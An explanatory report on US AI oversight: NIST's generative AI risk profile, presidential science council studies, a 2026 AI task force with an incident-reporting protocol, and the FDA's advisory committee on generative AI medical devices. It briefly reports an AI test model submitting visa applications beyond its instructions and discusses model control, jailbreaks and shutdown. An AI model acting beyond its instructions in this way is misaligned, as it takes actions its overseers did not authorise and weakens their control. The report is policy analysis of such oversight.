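NIST found in 2024 that no formal channel existed for reporting AI incidents. Several public databases collected cases, but their operators chose what to include as they went along, sometimes by the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that each organisation decide the minimum details to record, such as the system, the date, what happened and whom it affected. This is a smaller step than the national pilot reporting system that the National AI Advisory Committee had recommended in November 2023, because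 each organisation would keep its own log.

### How the profile works

The profile first describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
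| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and correct guesses about it |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing power, with its energy use and emissions |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages; outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless distrust, emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | False or misleading material on a large scale |
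| Information security | Help for hackers; attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults in outside data, models or software that users cannot trace |

NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It cited research on weapons in which language models gave little more help than a search engine. That research covered models available by mid-2024, so anyone assessing a newer model needs more recent evidence.

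The rest of the main text consists of tables of suggested actions, arranged by the framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and their subcategories. Each action has a code, such as MS-2.5-003 for the third action under Measure 2.5, which covers whether a system is valid and reliable. Tags beside each action show which of the 12 risks it addresses, and a line under each table lists the kinds of work the table concerns, such as deployment or procurement. Measure has 72 actions, Govern 58, Manage 43 and Map 39.

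The working group's choice of subjects strongly affected these tables. About a third of the actions are tagged for information integrity, many of them because they deal with content provenance, while only four are tagged for environmental impacts. NIST acknowledged that the actions mainly address the group's four subjects and wrote that it might add others later, so the number of actions for a risk is a poor guide to how serious NIST considered it.

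### Confabulation, from description to evidence

Most people call confabulation "hallucination". NIST noted in the profile that some commenters objected to that word because it attributes human characteristics to a machine. NIST's definition covers false statements, answers that depart from what the user asked or supplied, and answers that contradict earlier ones. Confabulation happens because a language model picks words that are likely given its training data, and likely words can be false. It causes harm when someone believes the result and acts on it, such as a doctor who relies on a summary of a patient's records that contains an invented detail.

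Eighteen of the 212 actions are tagged for confabulation, and none of them is under Map. But Map includes two of the most useful actions for catching false statements, which are comparing outputs with known correct answers and fact-checking outputs. NIST tagged both actions for information integrity, so an organisation that searched the tables only for confabulation would miss them.

The table below applies some of these NIST actions to the state agency with the food-assistance chatbot. The evidence listed is illustrative, because NIST mostly lets the organisation decide what form evidence takes.

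| Suggested action | What the agency would have to produce |
|---|---|
| Set minimum thresholds for approving release (GV-1.3-002) | A dated limit, such as one wrong eligibility answer in 100, and the name of the official who approved it |
| Compare outputs with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001) | The test questions, the caseworkers' answer key, and the chatbot's scored answers |
| Check sources and citations (MS-2.5-003) | A count of answers that cite a rule which does not exist or does not support the answer |
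| Estimate the error in the measurements (MS-2.13-001) | A second marking of some of the same answers |
| Evaluate performance in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002) | Results from a trial with claimants |
| Monitor after release and record errors and near-misses (MG-4.1-002, MG-4.3-002) | A log of wrong answers and what staff did about each one |

The second marking can reverse the result. Suppose caseworkers mark six of 1,000 answers wrong, which is within the limit of ten. A more careful team then rechecks a random 200 of the 994 answers that passed and finds two more errors. At that rate, the caseworkers missed about ten errors, which puts the chatbot's error rate near 16 in 1,000, over the limit. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so the agency should recheck several hundred more answers before it decides whether to launch or reject the chatbot.

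Citation errors need to be counted separately from wrong answers because a correct answer can cite an invented source. A claimant who appeals a decision by quoting a nonexistent rule may lose, even if the chatbot was right that the claimant's family qualified.

### A guide without pass marks

Like the framework, the profile lets the agency set the limit. A neighbouring state could allow ten wrong answers in 100, test its chatbot just as carefully, and follow the same suggested action. NIST also wrote that not every action is relevant to every organisation, and it named no minimum set. A buyer learns little from a vendor's statement that it follows NIST AI 600-1 until the vendor shows which actions it took, what limits it set and what results it got.

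The profile is somewhat stronger on independence. NIST suggested outside evaluations in proportion to the risk, and advised that people who run red-teaming and similar exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model. However, the profile sets no consequences for ignoring this advice, and NIST set up no procedure to check whether organisations follow it.

NIST had legal and practical reasons for keeping the actions voluntary. It is a nonregulatory agency, as Reuters reported in *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023), and the executive order asked it for a companion to a framework that was already voluntary. In the profile, NIST added that organisations differ in their legal duties, resources and risk tolerance, and that the science of measuring AI was generally immature.

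These are good reasons not to demand the same error rate from a poetry generator and a tool that advises on drug doses, but weaker reasons for giving no numbers at all. A voluntary guide can include example limits for common uses, or ask organisations to publish the limits they choose, and neither would have made NIST a regulator. The best argument against example limits is that companies and courts might have treated them as official standards despite weak evidence. That argument doesn't apply to organisations publishing their own limits, which would have taken little effort and let buyers compare them.

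The 2,500 volunteers' contribution is harder to judge, because the profile doesn't show who proposed any of the actions. By contrast, footnotes in the National AI Advisory Committee's *AI Safety* document usually trace a claim to a named speaker or paper. NIST did write that the four subjects emerged as themes from its consultation with the group, and the range of the actions suggests that people with varied experience took part. For example, one action is for organisations to assess the health of workers exposed to violent or sexual material during model training.

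Open membership also does not ensure balanced membership, which the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires of appointed committees. A large AI company can pay someone to follow a working group for a year, while a small charity for benefit claimants probably can't. Someone still has to rank a long list of contributions. NIST halved the number of actions but did not rank the remaining 212 by importance, so a small agency with time for only ten has to decide for itself which matter most.

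### The profile and the consortium since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the framework remained in place. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, still links to the framework and to a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. NIST had planned to add risks and actions to the generative AI profile in future revisions as evidence accumulated.

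NIST now does much of its collaborative work on AI through a consortium, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest and had admitted over 200 organisations by February 2024. By June the consortium had more than 280 members and five working groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

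On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. The agency said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of US-developed AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* placed the change within the Trump administration's wider shift in approach to AI. Six task groups replaced the earlier five:

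- preliminary drafts of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems
- a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and effects
- gaps in evaluation methods
- weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, including inaccurate reasoning and leaks of sensitive information
- templates for documenting data, models and tests
- chemical and biological security, a group that NIST restarted from the old consortium

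NIST's work on preliminary standards, which it calls "zero drafts", could eventually supply some of what the profile lacks. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, gathers comments, writes a draft and submits it to the private bodies that set standards. A finished standard can contain requirements precise enough for an outsider to check, although it too would normally be voluntary.

In October 2026 NIST changed the page for prospective members, which now describes the consortium's aim as a measurement science for "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted this term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new wording does not by itself mean that the consortium's subject has changed.

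The consortium is much less open than the working group was. Under the rules in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, individuals cannot join. An organisation must pass screening and sign a research agreement that names every employee who will take part. This arrangement lets NIST draw on members' models, data and products, which a volunteer in an online workspace could rarely offer.

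The agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a single approved paragraph, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the text for clearance. These rules may stop companies from using membership as an advertisement, and the approved paragraph states that NIST endorses no products. The rules would also make it difficult for a member who thought a test method was flawed to tell anyone outside the consortium.

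## The US President's science council and its 2026 study of AI risk

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a group of scientists, engineers and executives, mostly from outside government, who advise the President. Recent presidents have each set up their own council by executive order and chosen its members. Two of these councils have taken up AI since the release of ChatGPT. President Biden's council began its work on AI in May 2023 by looking at generative AI's effects on society, and ended it in April 2024 with a report on AI in scientific research. President Trump's council was assigned in October 2026 to study the dangers of AI for a 120-day task force of officials.

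### The working group of 2023

Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, led the first council's working group on generative AI. The group set out to assess the technology's main opportunities and risks and to advise on developing and using it fairly, responsibly and safely. The council's members also included Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD.

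On 19 May 2023 the council held two public panels. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford spoke about AI in science. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Sendhil Mullainathan and the political scientist Sarah Kreps then spoke about AI's effects on society.

The working group also asked the public for written evidence, and nearly all its questions concerned deception. It wanted to know how people could get trustworthy information once anyone could produce convincing text, images and audio in bulk, and how they could check that a recording came from its supposed source. It asked which technologies and policies might detect or counter AI-made disinformation, how people could learn to recognise it, and how to keep AI-generated messages from drowning out the public's letters to elected representatives.

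Tests of a model can answer only a small part of this. If a congressional office receives 10,000 emails about a bill, its staff need to know how many came from real constituents. A benchmark might show that a model can write a persuasive email, but it cannot show how many people are using models to impersonate voters. The group would have needed evidence from email providers, social media companies and congressional offices to estimate that.

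### A presidential request changes the subject

The council met Biden in September 2023 to discuss how AI might be used in research, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. In his executive order on AI of 30 October, Biden gave the council 180 days to report on AI's potential role in research on major social and global problems. He wanted the report to cover obstacles to using AI in research and practices for using it responsibly.

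The deadline fell on 27 April 2024. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that the full council met online on 23 April to discuss and consider approving *Supercharging Research: Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Meet Global Challenges*. Greene and Tao had led the work on this report too. It covered more kinds of AI than the original inquiry, including systems that predict the weather or the properties of a new material. But it considered far fewer uses, because it dealt with research and left out most of what the working group had asked the public about.

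PCAST appears never to have published a report on AI-made disinformation, so people who sent in evidence on the subject got no public answer. But in the same executive order, Biden told the Commerce Department to study ways to authenticate and label AI-made content, and much of NIST's Generative AI Profile deals with content provenance.

A President is entitled to redirect a council that exists to advise him, and a report he has asked for has a better chance of being read. But the redirection moved the council away from deception, which Greene and Tao's group had chosen as the most urgent subject for public evidence, and towards a use of AI that most of its members, as scientists, already understood well. A reader who knows only the final report could easily mistake its scope for the council's own judgement of what mattered most about AI in 2024.

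### What the 2024 report advised on AI errors

Much of the report was about the opportunities AI offers. The council described uses in materials science, chip design, weather forecasting and the life sciences, and recommended wider access to computing power and federal data. It supported the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing power and other tools. GovCIO Media reported that the program's pilot was making its first allocations of computing power at about the same time.

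The council advised researchers to manage the risk of inaccurate, biased, harmful or irreproducible results from the start of a project. It suggested that funding agencies consider requiring applicants to submit a plan for responsible AI use, in which they would assess the risks and explain how people would supervise any automated steps. Agencies would provide sample procedures to limit the paperwork. The council also wanted NIST and the National Science Foundation to keep supporting research on how to measure an AI system's accuracy, reproducibility, fairness and resilience.

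The advice to start early is sound because some errors are much harder to catch than others. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to propose 1,000 new battery materials, makes the 50 most promising and finds that four work. The 46 failures waste time and money, but the experiment keeps them from becoming false findings. If a sociologist instead uses a language model to classify 1,000 interviews, the model's mistakes become part of the results. The sociologist can estimate the error rate by having people classify a random sample of the interviews without seeing the model's answers. The budget has to include this check from the start, because researchers are unlikely to find money for it after the paper is written.

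Like NIST's profile, the report set no acceptable error rate. This omission is easier to defend in research, where the tolerable rate depends on the size of the effect under study. A 5% error rate may not matter if two groups differ by 40 percentage points, but it could account for the whole result if they differ by three. The council could still have proposed that funding agencies ask applicants to state and justify a limit.

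### The executive order and the accord

Trump set up the present council in January 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it can have up to 24 members, and the President's science adviser and his AI and crypto "czar" were to be its co-chairs. The science adviser is Michael Kratsios, and the other co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Particle News reported that Sacks had already finished his 130 days as czar when the White House named the first 13 members. TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Su, who also served on Biden's council.

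The council's study grew out of two events at the White House on 29 September 2026. One was the signing of an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI, including systems that do not surpass human abilities. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If later rules use that definition, its breadth could determine whether they cover systems such as a benefits chatbot or only a handful of the most capable models.

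The other event was an accord between Trump and six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. All three could help with assurance, but an audit that a company commissions and keeps to itself gives outsiders little reason to rely on the company's claims. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

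### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force a few days later (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He chose four officials to lead it, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair. The others are Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

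Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It must analyse AI's risks and opportunities and report on them within 120 days, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. It must also put the accord into practice. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have such a body, but it works under a federal statute, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, supervises it. An AI organisation without similar backing would depend on its members' willingness to accept penalties.

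The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) listed three committees, a working group on the accord and a risk study.

| Part of the work | Leader | Who the leader is |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response committee | Emil Michael | Defense Department official |
| Critical infrastructure committee | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
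| Law enforcement and responsibility committee | Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the FTC |
| Working group on the accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of National Intelligence; National Cyber Director |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Co-chair of PCAST |

Only the last row describes work by an advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and minutes therefore apply to PCAST, but a task force made up entirely of officials can do all its work in private.

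Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The Act does not cover individual consultations, so these conversations need not leave a public record either.

### A protocol for reporting incidents

Michael's committee has the most concrete job. The White House wants it to review and develop ways for AI laboratories to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". A jailbreak is one or more requests that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

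The four leaders warned the companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", in a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, which means relying on existing laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might have a case against one that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid a serious breach. It would find it harder to act against a company that had made no such promise.

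The protocol revives part of the pilot reporting system that the National AI Advisory Committee recommended in 2023. That system would also have taken reports from deployers and users, whereas the task force's description of the protocol covers only the laboratories. Laboratories know most about breaches of their own systems but may never hear about harms that occur at a customer's workplace. A hospital whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, would have no obvious way to report it under the protocol.

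Michael's committee also has to decide what counts as an incident. Users try to jailbreak popular models all the time, and if companies had to report every success, the important cases would be hard to find. A better rule might require companies to promptly report any method that reliably gets a model to give dangerous help, and to provide a monthly count of the rest. Unintended behaviour is harder to define. Stan described the task force's first case as an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. That fits "other issues" better than a breach, a hack or a jailbreak, and if the protocol leaves that category vague, each company will decide which unintended behaviour to report.

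### The three areas of the PCAST study

At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from PCAST on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) listed three areas for the report: cybersecurity and the defence of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". Reuters separately reported that Sacks would lead a risk study, which is almost certainly the same project, given his position on the council.

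In cybersecurity, PCAST would have to consider how much AI helps attackers and how well their likely targets can cope. Testers can study the first question by setting a model loose on a simulated network. Answering the second requires evidence from the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. A newly discovered software flaw may be a minor problem for a bank that installs the fix overnight, but a serious one for a rural water utility that has no security staff and needs three months to install it. On defences, PCAST could start with the previous council's February 2024 report on making critical infrastructure more resilient, though it predates today's models.

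Dual-use applications can serve both good and harmful ends. A model that helps a researcher design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Assessors commonly measure this risk by comparing how well people do on a task with and without the model. The weapons research that NIST cited in its 2024 profile is too old to establish the risk from the models of late 2026. PCAST will also have trouble publishing its evidence, because a detailed account of where a model helped could be useful to an attacker.

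"Model control and accountability" is the least clear of the three. Control could mean preventing thieves from copying a model, preventing the model from acting beyond its instructions, or making sure that people can shut it down. These problems require different remedies. Better server security would not stop a test model from filing visa applications, and a thief with a copy of a model could remove any limits on what it may do online. Accountability raises the question of who is responsible for any damage: the developer, the business that deployed the model, or the person who gave it the task. PCAST will have to choose which of these questions it can cover properly, and it should explain its choice, because its recommendations will largely depend on it.

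The three areas leave out AI-made disinformation, which the 2023 group began with, and jobs, which the task force passed to the Labor Department. They focus more on dangers that a hostile state, a criminal or an uncontrolled model might cause than on the everyday failures that took up much of the National AI Advisory Committee's work, such as biased or inaccurate decisions about benefits.

### Evidence and access to models

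Neither the task force nor PCAST appears to have published any terms for the council's access to models. According to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), the council advises the President and makes recommendations on American leadership in science and technology. Executive Order 14177, which created the council, requires federal agencies to give its co-chairs scientific and technical information on request, as far as the law allows, but it gives PCAST no power to demand anything from a company.

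Federal agencies should have plenty to share. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available. Reviews like this should have produced evidence on at least the first two areas of the study. The federal testing center could also contribute, although its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to a November PBS News report.

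Outsiders may be unable to check some of this evidence. As of September, the government had not published its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If PCAST uses results from that framework to conclude that a class of models is safe enough, readers will not know what the tests measured or what counted as a pass. The council could reduce this problem by publishing the test methods and a general description of the results while keeping dangerous details classified.

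Several council members run or have invested in companies that build AI models or sell the chips for them, and they may know things that no agency does. Their knowledge can help the council ask better questions, but it is a poor substitute for documents and test results. Other members cannot examine an executive's recollection of an internal test, and the executive may not be free to discuss it. Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), which is another reason the study should include its evidence.

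### When the study is due

Reuters gave no due date for the study. The task force's 120 days, counted from the adoption of its charter, end on 12 February 2027, so PCAST would have to deliver before then for the task force to use its work. Biden's council had 180 days after his order to study one subject on which much of the evidence was already public, and its working group had been studying AI for five months before the order. The new council has at most two-thirds of those 180 days to study three subjects, while companies continue to release new models.

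By 5 December 2026, 51 days into the task force's term, no draft or findings from the study appeared to be public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally exempts subcommittees, so a small group under Sacks could write most of the report in private, but only if PCAST itself then discusses the text properly and passes it on. The full council should therefore meet to consider the report before the task force's term ends.

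## The FDA's advisers on generative AI in medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a company from selling a medical device in the United States, so advice to it may affect a binding decision. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss devices that depend on generative AI for their output or main function. A second meeting, on 6 November 2025, covered generative AI for mental health. Both meetings concerned whole categories of product, so members advised on the evidence the FDA should expect from any company.

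Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, told the 2024 meeting that the agency had authorised 950 devices with some form of AI and that none used generative AI, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024).

### A meeting built around set questions

The FDA wrote eight questions for its advisers and published them before the meeting, at the end of a 30-page briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The questions covered evaluating performance before marketing, managing risk, and monitoring performance after marketing. For each of these three topics, members heard from FDA staff or invited speakers, questioned them, and then worked out their answers. Each day's public hearing came before that day's deliberations, so members could use what they heard.

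The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports the committee's answers in phrases such as "the Committee generally agreed" and records no votes. The minutes name the members who challenged speakers, but their account of the deliberations repeats the summary. To find out which member doubted an answer, a reader has to search the transcript, which runs to 200 pages for the first day alone.

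Set questions make advice easier to use, because each answer corresponds to something a company might have to submit. They also limit the discussion. The FDA asked what information it should have about these devices, but not whether to keep some off the market until testing improves. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, came close to that question at the public hearing when he argued that some generative devices should be placed in the FDA's highest risk class by default. The committee did not take up his proposal in its answers. Members preferred to match the evidence to each device's risk, as the FDA already does.

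The FDA screened committee members for conflicts of interest, according to the first day's transcript, FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which has the same title as the briefing paper. The screening covered members' investments, consulting, grants, patents and jobs, along with the interests of their spouses, minor children and employers. The agency can waive a conflict if it needs a member's services enough, but it issued no waivers for this meeting. It did not screen the industry representative, Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic, who spoke for the whole industry. The roster lists her separately from the voting members.

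Some invited speakers also disclosed interests. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops ways to evaluate medical AI, had co-founded a company that the FDA described as "unaffected". That description is hard to assess when the agenda names no product, since general advice on testing could help or hurt almost any company in the field.

### Device classes and the lifecycle approach

The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk. A company with a low- or moderate-risk device can usually show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the company can ask for a new classification through the De Novo route. High-risk devices need full premarket approval. In its briefing paper, the FDA wrote that a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from a non-generative device with the same purpose, which would make equivalence hard to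 show. De Novo would then be the likely route for many products. It lets the FDA attach special controls, such as monitoring after release or a duty to report when a device does not perform as intended.

Some health software falls outside this system. The briefing paper describes an app that looks up published interactions between a herb and a drug, which the FDA generally leaves alone because the risk is low. A generative version might invent an interaction, or it might suggest a different treatment, which would take it beyond its intended use and closer to medical advice. The company's stated purpose would be the same for both versions, but the FDA would have less reason to assume that the generative one would keep to it.

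The FDA spreads assurance over the "total product life cycle", from a device's design to its use in hospitals and homes. The briefing paper divides an AI system's life into seven phases: planning, data collection, model building, validation, deployment, monitoring, and evaluation of real-world performance. Evidence from the later phases can make up for some uncertainty at the time of release. Companies therefore have more work to do after the FDA allows a device to be sold, and are sometimes legally required to do it.

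### Evaluating performance before marketing

The FDA asked what it would need to know to judge a generative device whose underlying model might change and whose training data might be largely unknown. Many such devices use a foundation model, a large model that one company trains on broad data and others adapt for particular tasks. The device maker may be unable to find out how the model works or what data it was trained on.

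A generative device might accept a scan, laboratory results and a doctor's typed notes. The FDA acknowledged in the briefing paper that nobody could reasonably test every conceivable input and that slight changes in wording can alter the response. A program meant to summarise a medical appointment might also add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, and it would then be acting as a diagnostic device that the FDA had never reviewed.

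In the first part of its answer, the committee wanted companies to describe a device's specific uses, the care setting, the role and training of any person who checks the output, the types of patients in the data, the limits on inputs and outputs, the known ways it can fail, and whether its model can change. A standard data sheet could hold much of this.

Members asked for the usual performance measures, such as the share of sick patients a diagnostic device identifies, and others that matter more for generative AI. These included how much the output varies when the input stays the same, how often the device invents content, how serious its errors are, and how well it handles unusual cases. They also wanted companies to report results for different populations and settings, and to submit a monitoring plan with the application. The committee considered that plan especially important when the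 company knew little about the foundation model.

The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) report that Aldo Badano of the FDA compared three ways to get such measurements. Benchmarks allow large-scale comparisons, but a model can fit the test data too closely. Expert reviewers can judge clinical relevance, but they are expensive and may disagree. A second AI model can score many outputs quickly, but people have to check that information is not leaking between the two models.

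Rajpurkar explained that automatic scoring needs care because common measures of text similarity miss medical meaning. For example, "no sign of a fracture" and "sign of a fracture" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. His team had developed scores that compare the medical terms and anatomy in a draft with those in an expert's report.

Pratik Shah, a committee member, suggested that when a model was not trained entirely on clinical data, the maker could either narrow the model's scope or test which outputs users prefer. User preference is weak evidence of safety, because a doctor might well prefer a clear, well-organised report that puts a tumour in the wrong lung.

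The sharpest disagreement was about comparative studies. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, wanted to move away from them towards continuous checks in each hospital, because the technology changes over time. Apurv Soni, a committee member, replied that randomised trials might be slow, but researchers could also use natural experiments or comparison groups built from other data. Dreyer agreed that testing the device alone was not enough, but still thought rigid comparative studies could be inefficient.

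Soni had the better case on effectiveness, because Dreyer's continuous checks can show that software still writes accurate reports, but not whether patients do better than they would without it. The checks are more useful for finding a fault that appears after release. The committee later supported both real-world trials and continuous monitoring, but did not say which devices would need a comparison group or propose a maximum error rate.

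### Managing risk

On the second topic, the FDA asked which new uses generative AI made possible and what new controls they would need. The committee worried most that fluent, human-sounding output seems intelligent and encourages people to rely on it too much. Members considered it essential to safety that a trained person review the output, but warned that training clinicians would not be enough by itself.

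Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a company whose radiologists have used AI since 2016, presented figures on human review to the meeting. A panel of experts examined 3,000 reports for which an AI system had drafted the "impression", or conclusion. They found that 4.8% of the drafts contained an error that could affect patient care. The errors included wrong numbers, the wrong side of the body, missed findings and unsuitable recommendations. After radiologists edited the drafts, the error rate fell to 1% according to one passage of the minutes and 0.5% according to another.

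Kottler's results apply to specialists who can compare a draft with the image. They provide little evidence about patients at home or tired doctors who must judge answers outside their specialty. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, asked what error rate would be acceptable in primary care or emergency departments, where AI might work with less supervision. Kottler answered that errors with a significant effect on patients were unacceptable, but did not give a rate. She also concluded that generative AI might not be suitable for autonomous use in radiology.

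The committee wanted device makers, health systems and clinicians to share responsibility. Sonja Fulmer of the FDA pointed out that the agency regulates only the makers. The FDA can therefore require a company to supply instructions and collect data, but it has no similar authority over a hospital that gives its radiologists too little time to check the drafts. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego proposed a framework that would also make hospitals responsible for local testing and monitoring. The committee endorsed the general idea but did not say who would enforce the hospitals' responsibilities.

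### Monitoring after marketing

The FDA's third topic was how to maintain accuracy after release. It asked about devices that adapt to new data, devices at many sites, and devices that send queries to consumer AI services outside the FDA's oversight. Even if the software stays the same, performance can decline because of "data drift", a change in the incoming data that can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins treating different patients.

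The committee recommended automated checks for drift and invented content, and regular comparisons between each site's data and the training data. It also wanted records of the corrections clinicians make, results for different patient groups, and long-term tracking of patients' health. Steven Posnack, a federal health official on the committee, suggested a limited trial between authorisation and national release, and members included such a phase in their advice.

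They also wanted to build on an existing tool, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will validate each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without another application. This works well for improvements the maker schedules itself, but helps less if the foundation model's developer changes the model without warning.

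The committee advised obtaining as much information as possible about models outside the device maker's control and finding ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty. It called for new tools to study how a foundation model affects a device, but did not describe any. Dreyer proposed tracking the device's outputs and separately validating each change in the underlying model.

Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health, another member, asked whether a device that performs poorly at one hospital should be recalled everywhere. Dreyer thought the FDA might consider giving responsibilities to the organisations that deploy devices. He said that when a change in scanning procedures makes a tool less accurate, clinicians either go back to the old procedure or stop using the tool for that purpose. The committee did not set a threshold for treating a local problem as a national one.

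Members and speakers also disagreed about what monitors should treat as the correct answer. Dreyer and others favoured comparing AI drafts with the reports that clinicians finally sign. Peter Elkin, a member, objected that one clinician's correction may be wrong and suggested using several experts or the patient's later results. Dreyer replied that peer review and the large number of cases reduce this problem in radiology but accepted that other areas might need outcome measures.

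This monitoring costs money, partly because people still have to judge much of the text, as Google's Dale Webster told the meeting. Maddox warned that heavy requirements could leave small and rural hospitals without any AI tools. Elkin thought shared data systems could reduce the burden. The American College of Radiology was already collecting data from 15 pilot sites so that hospitals could compare their results with national figures. Such a registry would especially help hospitals with too few cases to detect a problem alone.

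### An example device

Suppose a company wants to sell software that drafts the conclusion of a chest X-ray report. The table applies the committee's advice to this software, along with methods from the FDA's 2026 discussion paper as summarised in Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the company does | Result that prompts action |
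|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Limits the software to adults' X-rays in hospitals where a radiologist views the image, edits the draft and signs it | Output outside this use, such as a treatment plan |
| Benchmark | Runs 2,000 X-rays from ten hospitals through the software several times; experts score the drafts by rules set in advance | Serious errors in over 3% of drafts overall, or over 5% at any hospital |
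| Shadow deployment | Runs the software on new patients' X-rays without showing the drafts to the treating staff | Error rates above the same limits |
| Reader study | Has radiologists read similar X-rays with and without drafts | More missed findings with the drafts |
| Monitoring | Has independent radiologists re-read 400 random X-rays from each hospital every quarter | Serious errors in over 5% of drafts at any hospital |
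| Model change | Repeats the benchmark before a new version of the foundation model goes into use | Failure of either benchmark limit |

A year after release, one of the ten hospitals replaces its scanner. The next quarterly check finds serious errors in 28 of its 400 drafts, or 7%, compared with eight, or 2%, at each of the other nine hospitals. The rate across all ten is 2.5% (100 of 4,000 drafts), so only the limit for individual hospitals is exceeded. The company then knows to suspend the software at that site, test it on images from the new scanner, and find out whether other customers have bought the same model.

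The independent readers also guard against mistaking a drop in corrections for an improvement in the software. If radiologists corrected 5% of the drafts in the first month and 2% in the sixth, the software might have improved, or the radiologists might have stopped checking so carefully. Fresh readings by people who have not seen the drafts can distinguish the two, which a count of corrections alone can't do. The number of readings needed depends on the size of the change the company wants to detect.

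### The mental health meeting of November 2025

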